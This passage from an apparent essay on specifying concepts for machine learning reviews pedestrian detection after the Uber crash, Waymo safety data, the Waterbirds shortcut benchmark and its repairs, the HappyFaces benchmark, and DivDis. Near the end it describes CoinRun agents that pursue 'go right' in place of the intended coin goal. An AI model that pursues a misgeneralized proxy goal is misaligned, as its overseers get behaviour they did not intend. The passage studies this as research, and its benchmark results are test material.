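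The team also used software to list what people were wearing, carrying or doing in five collections of photographs. Each collection lacked some features that appeared in the others. Barzamini and colleagues cite an earlier inspection that found no pictures of people in wheelchairs in a commonly used pedestrian dataset. A detector trained on that dataset could score very well on similar photographs without anyone learning whether it recognised a wheelchair user.

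To test whether filling such gaps helps, they gathered 2,797 images from elsewhere that showed features missing from one collection, CityPersons. They added about 2,000 of these to the training set and divided the rest between validation and testing. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds the pedestrians, draws accurate boxes around them and raises few false alarms. On unseen images, one detector's score rose from 0.30 to 0.39 and another's from 0.15 to 0.27.

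More training data usually helps, however, so the team also tried adding the same number of images chosen at random. The second detector then reached 0.25, only 0.02 less than with the targeted images. The paper's text gives the gain from random images as about 0.01, but its charts show 0.10, so most of the improvement came from having more data. Nearly half of the 841 test images also seem to have come from the pool selected for the missing features, which would favour the targeted method. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the specification itself made the detectors better.

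The search half of this method would be easier to apply to a concept like harm than the scoring half. Anyone could search books for the words that occur near "harm", and the list might well include cases that a designer had forgotten. But Barzamini and colleagues could compare 0.25 with 0.27 only because people had already drawn boxes around the pedestrians in the test photographs.

Checking a dataset against written requirements can also reveal its flaws. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) wrote 17 requirements for a car approaching a UK crossing and checked a public dataset against them. The dataset had no people with disabilities, nobody running and no British roads. Most of the pedestrians were much closer than the 50 metres at which the car would have to decide to stop. Another requirement was that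 the labels mark every pedestrian correctly, since a detector trained on photographs with unlabelled people may learn to miss people too. The team found no account of how the dataset's makers had checked their labels.

To keep the example simple, Gauerhof and colleagues assumed that people cross only at crossings. Uber's engineers had made a similar assumption two years earlier, but Gauerhof and colleagues wrote theirs into the specification, where a reviewer can object to it.

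### Using human performance as the standard

Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, avoid defining "pedestrian" at all, because they think there is no consensus on what the word covers. They propose that if a change to an image makes no difference to what people recognise in it, it should make no difference to what the detector recognises. For a detector *f*, an image *x* and a change *T* of strength *θ*, such as added noise, the requirement is:

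f(T(x, θ)) = f(x) for every θ that leaves human recognition intact

Some outputs should change predictably with the input. If a pedestrian moves left in the picture, the box around the pedestrian should move left by the same amount, and the label should stay the same.

Engineers first choose a kind of change that people cope with, then describe it mathematically and search for the largest amount that people can tolerate. Hu and colleagues demonstrated this with random noise. They estimated the limit with a formula based on research into human vision, rather than by showing people the images. For one street photograph, they calculated that noise would be invisible up to a variance of 0.067. Noise with a variance of only 0.001 made YOLOv4, a widely used detector, mistake a sign for a traffic light.

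The noise also made YOLOv4 detect a car it had previously missed. This too breaks the requirement, even though the new answer is better, because the requirement compares the detector's outputs only with each other. A detector that missed every wheelchair user both before and after the noise would pass. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not yet handle changes that are hard to express mathematically, such as a pedestrian putting on different clothes.

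Still, this is the only test so far in the Tempe story that can be run without knowing what is in the picture, because it depends only on which changes people ignore. A similar test could work for evaluative concepts. If rewording a description of an injury doesn't change whether people call it harm, it shouldn't change a model's verdict either. Passing would show that the model is consistent, but its verdicts could still be wrong.

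### What Uber repaired, and how it checked

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December with redesigned software. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. It could assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk. In an emergency, it braked without the earlier one-second delay, and it braked hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber also left the Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second person back in the car and limited its speed to 25 mph.

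Uber's engineers could design these changes without any new labelled pictures. Keeping an object's earlier positions works whether it is a person, a bicycle or something unknown, because an object that moves a short distance is probably still the same object. The car can also brake for an obstacle without identifying it correctly. The goal of crossing in the middle of a block came from ordinary knowledge about pedestrians. Most of the redesign didn't close the concept gap, but made the car less dangerous when it failed to recognise something.

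To test the repairs, Uber ran the data from the crash through the new software, which classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software also predicted that she would cross and started braking in time to prevent the collision, according to the results Uber gave the NTSB. Uber needed ground truth to judge these outputs, and it had it because everyone knew by then what the object was and where it had gone. But the test was easy because the engineers knew the answer while they were making the repairs, and crossings they had never seen would have been a fairer test.

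The one-second delay was meant to prevent false alarms, so removing it required a separate check. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph. To count false alarms, someone has to determine after each hard stop whether there was any danger.

### Driverless cars in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to company figures in Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The figures cover city streets in five metropolitan areas. Waymo estimated the human rate from police reports and applied a 32% correction to the injury crashes because drivers don't report every crash.

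An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar difference. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same areas and years, as ConsumerAffairs reported in *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The rate for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police was 68% lower overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

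Injuries are good ground truth because they don't depend on how the car classified anyone. But they measure how the whole vehicle performs, so a car that stops for every obstacle could have an excellent record with a poor concept of a pedestrian. Averages can also hide rare failures, a criticism the safety researcher Phil Koopman makes of such figures in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

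Some of those failures happened on freeways, which Waymo's figures leave out. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three Waymo driverless cars drove into a construction zone in California on 5 November 2026, and that the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended its freeway rides nationwide.

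Waymo had already tried to fix this fault. After similar incidents in the spring, it paused its freeway rides, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. It returned to freeways in July, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* concluded that the fixes hadn't fully solved the problem. According to the recall filing, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars might have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

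The two causes need different fixes. More labelled pictures of cones and barriers could help a car that doesn't recognise a closure, but would do little for one that recognises it and drives in anyway. Better knowledge of smiles would likewise not have changed what Hibbard's machine was rewarded for. Engineers can tell the two causes apart by looking at what the car detected before it entered. The highway authorities know which lanes they have closed, so Waymo can score every new version against the right answer. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it considers reopening the freeways to them.

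## Bird classifiers that learned the background

When a Waymo car drives into a closed lane, engineers can check whether it detected the closure. An image classifier that goes wrong may likewise have never learned the intended feature, or it may have learned the feature but given it too little weight. Researchers often study this with Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built around a shortcut they chose for their 2019 paper, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

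The task is to sort birds into waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, and landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues cut the birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. In the training set, about 95% of each kind of bird were placed on the matching background.

| Bird | Background | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
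| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 1.2% |

A classifier that looked only at the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) right and the other 240, which show birds in unusual settings, wrong. A classifier that looked at the bird would get every image right, so the labels slightly favour the intended concept. If bird type and background always matched, the labels would fit both classifiers equally well.

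### What an average hides

The test images put half of each kind of bird on each background, so that even the rare combinations have enough pictures to measure. Sagawa and colleagues report two scores. Average accuracy weights the four groups by their shares of the training set. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups *g* of (accuracy on *g*)

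After ordinary training, their network had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same data with different settings. It also averaged 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 72.6%. This second network correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water, but only 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. The two networks can have the same average because waterbirds on land make up so little of it that a network could get every one wrong and lose only 1.2 points.

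### Why training finds the background first

Networks like these learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights in the direction that most reduces its average error. With the usual measure of error, each image pushes the network's output toward the correct label with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to that label. At the start, *p* is around 0.5 for every image, so all the images push about equally. Using a feature of the bird would reduce the error on all 4,795 images, while using the background would reduce it on 4,555 and increase it on 240. Based on these counts alone, the network should learn to use the bird.

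Classifiers learn the background because it is easier to learn than the bird. Forest and sea differ in colour and texture across most of the picture, whereas a duck and a crow differ in details of shape that change with the bird's pose. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani et al., 2022) explains the cow-and-grass problem in the same way. Many settings of a large network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and gradient descent typically finds one that uses little of the network's capacity. Recognising the texture of grass takes less capacity than recognising a cow.

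Results from early in training on Waterbirds fit this account. After one pass through the training images, Sagawa and colleagues' network had an average accuracy of 93.8% on the test images and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% and 0%.

Further training helps less than one might expect. Suppose the network now gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the ordinary images and 0.01 on the unusual ones. The ordinary images together pull with a strength of about 46 (4,555 × 0.01) and the unusual ones with about 238 (240 × 0.99), so the unusual images now dominate. The network can reduce its error on them either by learning about birds or by memorising the 240 pictures. After 300 passes through the training images, it classified essentially all of them correctly, including the waterbirds on land, but it still misclassified 40% of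 new images from its worst group.

Making memorisation harder doesn't solve this by itself. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, models trained the ordinary way stopped fitting the rare images, because those images contribute little to the average error. Worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%.

### Repairs and the labels they use

Each Waterbirds picture has two true labels, one for the bird and one for the background. Scoring any of the repairs below requires both labels on the test images. The repairs differ in which labels they use for training and for choosing settings such as the length of training. Researchers choose those settings using a separate validation set of about 1,200 images.

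The most direct repair is to show the network all four groups equally often, which raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0% in the tests by Sagawa and colleagues. Their own method, group DRO (for "distributionally robust optimization"), reached 91.4%. It minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error:

min over weights *θ* of (max over groups *g* of the average error on *g*)

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group, increases it when the group's error is high, and then takes a training step that counts each image by its group's weight. This works well only if something stops the network from memorising the training set, because once the error is near zero on every group, there is no worst group left to improve. Without a strong penalty or early stopping, group DRO reached just 76.9% worst-group accuracy. The method uses both labels on all 4,795 training images and on the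 validation images.

Labelling every background takes a lot of work, so other methods try to infer which images are unusual. Liu and colleagues train one network, collect the training images it gets wrong, and train a second network on a set in which those images appear many times. The first network got 87.5% of the waterbirds on land wrong. Such images made up 19.1% of its mistakes, compared with 1.2% of the training set. The second network reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%.

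This method uses only the bird labels in training, but it still needs background labels on the validation images. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, which is no better than ordinary training. However, a small validation set was enough. With only 119 validation images, the method still reached 86.9%.

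MaskTune, the method of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, needs background labels only for the final scoring. It finds the parts of each image that most influenced a trained network, blanks them out, and trains the network for one more pass so that it has to use other features. This raised worst-group accuracy from 80.8% to 86.4% on a corrected version of Waterbirds. The method blanks out whatever the network used first, so it helps only if that feature was a shortcut.

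Finally, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced only the last layer of the network. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer produces the answer from a weighted sum of them. The team trained a network in the ordinary way, then discarded its last layer and fitted a new one to validation images in which all four groups were the same size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The method uses both bird and background labels on the validation images, first to choose a setting and then to train the last layer, but no background labels on the training set.

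| Method | True labels used in training | True labels used to choose settings | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Sagawa and colleagues) | Bird | Bird and background | 63.7% | 97.0% |
| Equal sampling of groups | Bird and background | Bird and background | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Group DRO | Bird and background | Bird and background | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Training twice | Bird | Bird and background | 86.7% | 93.3% |
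| MaskTune (corrected images) | Bird | Bird | 86.4% | 93.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | Bird; also background on validation images | Bird and background | 92.9% | 94.2% |

The corrections behind the MaskTune figures matter for the other results too. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that some backgrounds already had birds in them and that some landbirds were labelled "waterbird", which they attributed to similar species names. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still lists the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as waterbirds. All three names contain the letters "tern", and the tern is one of the seabirds on the original list, so the error probably came from a text search. The test would have marked a network wrong for correctly calling a meadowlark in a forest a landbird.

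Ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% on the corrected images, compared with the 60.0% first reported. Better labels can't explain the whole difference, since other teams had already reached between 72.6% and 74.9% on the uncorrected images. But labeling errors caused some of the apparent failure to learn the concept, even though the dataset's makers controlled every picture.

### Whether the network had already learned the bird

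Last-layer retraining doesn't change the layers that compute the features, so if it works, those layers must already have been extracting information about the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by placing the test birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on their version of the usual 95% mix had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained only on grey backgrounds did only slightly better on the grey images, at 95.5%. Even a network trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds scored 94% on the grey images, but only 38.4% on the ordinary ones.

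These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds, so the team also trained networks from scratch on pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which are easy to tell apart, and the bottom half showed something harder, such as a car or a truck. The bottom half always matched the label, and the top half matched it in 95% or 99% of cases. A new last layer could recover the harder feature from these networks almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone.

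Retraining only the last layer can't fix everything. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, while people classify by shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on pictures with the original textures removed, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81%. Presumably the earlier layers had not extracted enough information about shape for the last layer to use.

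For Waterbirds, though, there is strong evidence that the network failed mostly because of how it used its features. This is encouraging for ontology identification. If an AI system already represents the thing people care about, its makers need to find that representation and connect the goal to it, which may take far fewer examples than teaching the concept from scratch. They still need some correctly labeled examples in which the intended feature and the shortcut lead to different answers.

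### Chest X-rays and groups nobody listed

The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had a similar problem in real medical data, with the hospital in place of the background. Someone could divide those X-rays into four groups, by hospital and by whether the patient had pneumonia, and apply group DRO, but that might not be enough. The team found that networks could also identify which department within Mount Sinai had taken an X-ray. Departments can differ greatly in how many sick patients they see, so a network could still use the department as a clue after the hospitals were balanced.

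Recognising the hospital didn't explain every failure. A network trained only on Mount Sinai's X-rays couldn't gain anything from telling hospitals apart, yet its AUC fell from 0.802 on new Mount Sinai images to 0.717 on images from the NIH. Differences in patients, equipment or labels might have contributed.

Newer medical models show signs of other shortcuts. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six widely used models, and all of them did worse at detecting collapsed lungs when the X-ray showed no drain. A model that relies on drains mainly finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed, though a detector would be most useful for patients without one.

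Good averages can hide other weaknesses as well. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used earlier hospital notes to estimate how likely each patient was to have a given condition. The models tended to do worse among the patients at highest risk. Shortcuts may not be the cause, since the team found that these patients' images are also harder to classify, but a hospital would want to know about the weaker performance either way.

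### Larger models and more data

The Waterbirds repairs date from 2019 to 2022 and mostly use ResNet-50, a network that is tiny by current standards. Many newer vision models learn from images paired with text, often billions of pairs from the web, so their shortcuts don't come from any single labelled dataset. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 such models to see whether the problem shrinks as models grow.

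The first of three tests measured general accuracy on ImageNet. The second measured worst-group accuracy at classifying hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which few men are blond, so gender is a shortcut. The third measured worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, in which the model has to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may be misleading. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the larger model or dataset always did better and 0 means no relationship.

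| | ImageNet | One shortcut (CelebA) | Two shortcuts (UrbanCars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models also tend to have better training data, so Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger ones gained 2.6 points on ImageNet but lost 0.6 on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars, where individual results varied widely. The benefit of size for the single shortcut mostly disappears in this fairer comparison. More training data looks like the better remedy, and carefully filtered data may help further. Models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size, though the two sets of models also differed in design.

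Average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. Two of the models scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 86.4% and 31.2%.

The largest of these models has 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and all of them only match pictures to text. Assistants that can discuss a picture are usually larger. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 of them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, on 124 shortcuts found in ordinary photographs. In one example, a person holding an umbrella leads a model to answer that it is raining, although the sun is visibly shining. Every model did worse than random guessing on the original photographs, but the team had selected photographs that GPT-4o got wrong, and other models may well make the same mistakes.

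The newly generated pictures are a fairer test, at least for models that played no part in selecting them. On pictures containing the misleading feature, o3 scored 50.0%, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions, and guessing would give about 41%. Larger models weren't reliably better here either. The larger of two Meta Llama models scored five points higher than the smaller on ordinary questions but almost five points lower on the misleading pictures.

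Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on examples of some shortcuts and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the new shortcuts rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so it had learned something general about ignoring misleading context. But its overall performance fell by about 14 points. Context is often informative, so a model that relies on it less will miss some things it used to get right.

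Another repair tries to remove the association after the model has learned it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.6-7B, a small open model, on pictures that showed an object's usual surroundings without the object. The model falsely detected the object in 56% to 65% of them. Targeted retraining reduced the rate to between 12% and 23%.

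None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better. The results do show that models still relied on shortcuts when trained on billions of captioned images instead of thousands of labelled birds, and that making a model bigger did not reliably fix the problem.

### Knowing which feature was meant

Waterbirds is a good test of what happens when several concepts fit the same training labels almost equally well. Its makers could score the result because they had chosen every bird and background. But nearly all the fixes require someone to know that the background is the shortcut. Liu and colleagues say their own method needs a person to recognise the misleading feature and define the groups, which they expect to be difficult outside the laboratory.

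That knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. In one experiment on the celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels they gave group DRO with labels for lipstick, which is related to gender, and for four distractions such as glasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. Someone with a rough idea of what might be misleading a system could therefore get much of the benefit.

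If developers suspected that a model had confused flourishing with sounding pleased, they could collect conversations with people who sound pleased but are doing badly, and with people who complain but are doing well. The results on small validation sets suggest they might not need many of these conversations, as long as they knew which people were doing well.

In the same pictures, either the bird or the background can be the shortcut, depending on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues also had networks classify the background instead of the bird, which made the bird the misleading feature, and got similar results.

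## Captioned faces and asking people which concept was meant

Most of the Waterbirds repairs depended on a few pictures of birds in unusual settings. In 2022 the company Aligned AI released HappyFaces, an image set whose labelled pictures include no such exceptions.

Each picture shows a face, smiling or not, with the word HAPPY or SAD written on it. In the labelled set, every smiling face is captioned HAPPY and every unsmiling face SAD. A second, unlabelled set also includes mismatched pictures, such as a smiling face captioned SAD. As *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* points out, the labels would suit either an emotion detector or a text reader, and either could be intended.

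An algorithm therefore has to produce both classifiers, and can then ask a person about one mismatched picture. If the person labels an unsmiling face captioned HAPPY as "sad", they meant the expression, and their answer settles how to classify every other mismatched picture. The benchmark scores only how well the algorithm produces the two classifiers and doesn't test the questioning step.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

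The ideas behind the benchmark come largely from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, who explained them in AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Model splintering happens when the features or concepts behind a goal break down, and concept extrapolation means extending the old concept to situations where this has happened. In the labelled faces, the word and the expression always match, so a goal can be defined without distinguishing between them until mismatched pictures are introduced.

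Some concepts have one obvious successor. Relativity slightly changed the meaning of energy, but the new concept clearly continues the old one. Other concepts have several successors, as when everyday talk of hot and cold led both to physicists' definition of temperature and to the study of how warm people feel. Armstrong also sees votes for women as a fairly direct extension of the declaration that all men are created equal, although the declaration's writers did not intend this.

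Armstrong places these cases on a scale that runs from whether a car painted a new colour is still a car to changes of ontology, such as a diamond maximizer discovering that carbon atoms have parts. HappyFaces is close to the painted car, because its unlabelled pictures contain familiar words and expressions in new combinations. Armstrong told AXRP that he uses images as a toy problem for building a theory, and that success with images alone wouldn't justify using the method on a powerful AI.

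### Training two heads to differ

Aligned AI compared its own algorithms with DivDis, a method that Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. DivDis trains one network with several "heads". The heads share the layers that turn a picture into features, but each has its own last layer and gives its own answer. Training minimises

Σᵢ error(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ balance(fᵢ)

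Here fᵢ is one of the heads and error(fᵢ) is its average error on the labelled images. I(fᵢ; fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images. The optional balance term discourages a head from giving nearly every unlabelled image the same answer. The two λs weight the extra terms.

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. When the two possible answers are equally common, it ranges from 0 bits, if the heads are independent, to 1 bit, if each head's answer determines the other's. Two heads that always disagree also share 1 bit, which is why Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement. A head that always gives the opposite of the text reader's answer still relies on the text. D-BAT, a rival method introduced in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), does train its models to disagree on unlabelled data.

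After training, DivDis finds the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most, obtains labels for a few of them and keeps the head that predicts those labels most accurately.

Lee and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds after removing all 240 training pictures of birds in unusual settings. Ordinary training then had a worst-group accuracy of 7.0%. Group DRO, which relies on giving extra weight to unusual pictures, reached 47.1%. Both were below the 50% expected from guessing. DivDis reached 82.4% with two heads and 16 extra labels. Training two networks separately and choosing between them in the same way gave only 36.0%, presumably because both networks had learned to rely on the background.

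The gain was much smaller for collapsed lungs on X-rays, where the chest drain is the shortcut. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737.

### When few pictures conflict

The mix rate of HappyFaces is the share of unlabelled pictures in which the face and the word conflict. A low mix rate makes the task harder for any method, because there are fewer signs that the two features can come apart. It also creates a particular problem for DivDis. Suppose that half the faces smile, half the words are HAPPY, and the two kinds of mismatch are equally common. If a share *m* of the pictures conflict, a perfect text reader and a perfect emotion detector share

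I = 1 + m log₂ m + (1 − m) log₂(1 − m) bits

| Mix rate | Information shared by the two correct classifiers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 20% | 0.28 bits |
| 30% | 0.12 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

At a mix rate of 50%, the word gives no information about the expression, so DivDis can find the right pair of classifiers without any penalty. At 10%, the word predicts the expression nine times out of ten, and the objective penalises the right pair for the 0.53 bits of information they share.

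The network can lower this penalty by making its heads less alike than the real features are. Two independent heads that each answer "happy" half the time would disagree on 50 of every 100 unlabelled pictures. The word and the face conflict in only 10 of those 100, so at least 40 of the disagreements would have to be on pictures where they match. On each of these, one head would be wrong about both the word and the face. Training on the labelled pictures discourages such errors, since the word and the face match in all of them too, but a large network might fit those labels perfectly and still use accidental details to make its heads disagree on new pictures.

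*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measured this sensitivity on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a car or truck. DivDis did best when half the unlabelled pictures conflicted, and D-BAT did best when all of them did. Either method could lose up to 30 percentage points away from its best setting. As the share of conflicting pictures approaches zero, both should do no better than chance.

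More data of the same kind might not help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that when a misleading correlation doesn't vary detectably between sources of data, the stable features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

Aligned AI's best published score at a 10% mix rate was 0.925, where 1 means both classifiers are always right. Averaged over mix rates from 0% to 30%, the best score was 0.903. These scores are less impressive than they look because the baseline is 0.75, not 0.5. The validation pictures contain all four combinations of word and expression in equal numbers. Two classifiers that were right on the half where word and expression match and guessed on the rest would each score 50% + 25% = 75%. An algorithm that learned only to read the text and did so for both tasks would also average 75%, with 100% on words and 50% on expressions.

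A score of 0.925 is therefore 70% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score. That is a good result with so few conflicting pictures, but Aligned AI did not explain its method when it announced the scores.

### Getting the coin or going right

An ambiguity like the one between captions and smiles also arises in *CoinRun*, a simple platform game, where the system acts instead of only classifying images. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right earned exactly the same rewards. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents often ran past it and continued to the end of the level.

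In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied Aligned AI's ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels without rewards, with the coin in random places. ACE compared what the agent had seen there with the earlier levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at a typical image for each and choose the coin reward. The agent trained for a while on the new kind of level with the chosen reward, and the team then tested it on 50,000 levels.

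| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging the two candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, with a person's choice | 71.70% |

The first agent's score is high because the coin often lies in its path. Ordinary training added less than four points, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to better avoidance of monsters and lava. Unlike the ordinary agent, the ACE agents had also practised on the new kind of level, which may explain some of their advantage. But in one level the ACE agent went back for a coin while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, which suggests that the goal had changed too.

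Designers who can change the training levels have a simpler repair. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each level, the trained agent found coins wherever they were. The researchers knew beforehand that the coin's position was the problem, and they could give rewards in the altered levels. ACE worked without that knowledge or those rewards, though it still relied on a person who could recognise a coin. ACE is also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily judge how it arrived at those two candidates.

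### Where the candidates come from

A commenter named Koen objected that HappyFaces looks more like a clustering problem than a test of extending a goal. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups by similarity and use the labels to identify the two groups in which word and face match. Labelling one of the two mismatched groups "happy" and the other "sad", then swapping those labels, would produce both classifiers.

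Koen didn't expect this simple version to win, since it ignores the labels while forming the groups. It could also form the wrong groups, because photographs of faces differ in age, sex and lighting as well as expression. Still, the objection seems largely correct about this benchmark. Once an algorithm has found the four groups, it has little left to extrapolate, because every picture it will be given belongs to one of them.

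Another commenter asked what would stop entrants from cropping the images and training one classifier on the face and the other on the caption. The reply was that entrants would be asked not to, since cropping uses a person's knowledge of what the features are. Koen pointed out that a customer buying a safety system would want its engineers to use everything they know. Aligned AI agreed, and described the benchmark as a model of a narrower tool, one that would help such engineers notice when features that used to occur together stop doing so after a system is in use.

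Even without cropping, people supply some knowledge by deciding that there are two features. On AXRP, Armstrong gave the example of pictures with one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see a top digit and a bottom digit, but the upper-left curve of the top zero also predicts the label, as do hundreds of other fragments. The top and bottom digits are the useful candidates if the unlabelled pictures combine whole digits in new ways, while the left and right halves are the useful ones if the pictures combine those instead. The people who prepare the unlabelled data therefore strongly influence which concepts an algorithm finds.

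Using more heads to cover more candidates has had mixed results. Lee and colleagues tested this on collages of four small pictures, any of which was enough to predict the label. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%. On small colour photographs, the hardest of the four, it rose only from 51.5% to 53.4% (guessing gives 50%). Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from using more than two heads on a version of Waterbirds or on photographs of household and office objects, and DivDis did worse with 64.

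They also proved that variety alone can't guarantee a good candidate. Two unlabelled images with two possible labels each can be labelled in four ways, and any two of these labellings agree on at most one image. Without the correct labelling, the remaining three are still as varied as the method could require, but none gets more than one image right. In general, *n* images allow 2*n* − 1 candidates that differ this much from one another and are no better than guessing.

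The learner's inductive bias matters here too, as it did in Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts. When Benoit and colleagues replaced the best pretrained network with the second best, scores fell by up to 20 points. In another experiment, they kept the labels fixed and changed only the unlabelled pictures. One type of network's score fell from 89.2% to 55.4%, while another's rose from 56.7% to 77.0%.

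### Choosing with a person's help

If the right candidate is available, finding it may take very few answers. On the pictures of digits and vehicles, Lee and colleagues needed only one label when they chose the image on which the heads disagreed most. They also worked out how many labels are enough when the images are chosen at random:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

N is the number of heads, δ is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong one, and Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. With two heads, a 5% chance of a mistake and a difference of 50 percentage points, 36 labels suffice. With a million heads, 141 suffice. But the runner-up among a million would probably be nearly as good as the best head, and if the difference were 5 points, the formula would give about 14,000 labels.

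Researchers commonly ask people about the inputs a model is least certain of, but *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that this fails when the model has learned a shortcut, because it can be very confident where it is wrong. A network that reads captions would confidently classify a smiling face captioned SAD as sad. Comparing its output with an emotion detector's would flag that picture for a person to check.

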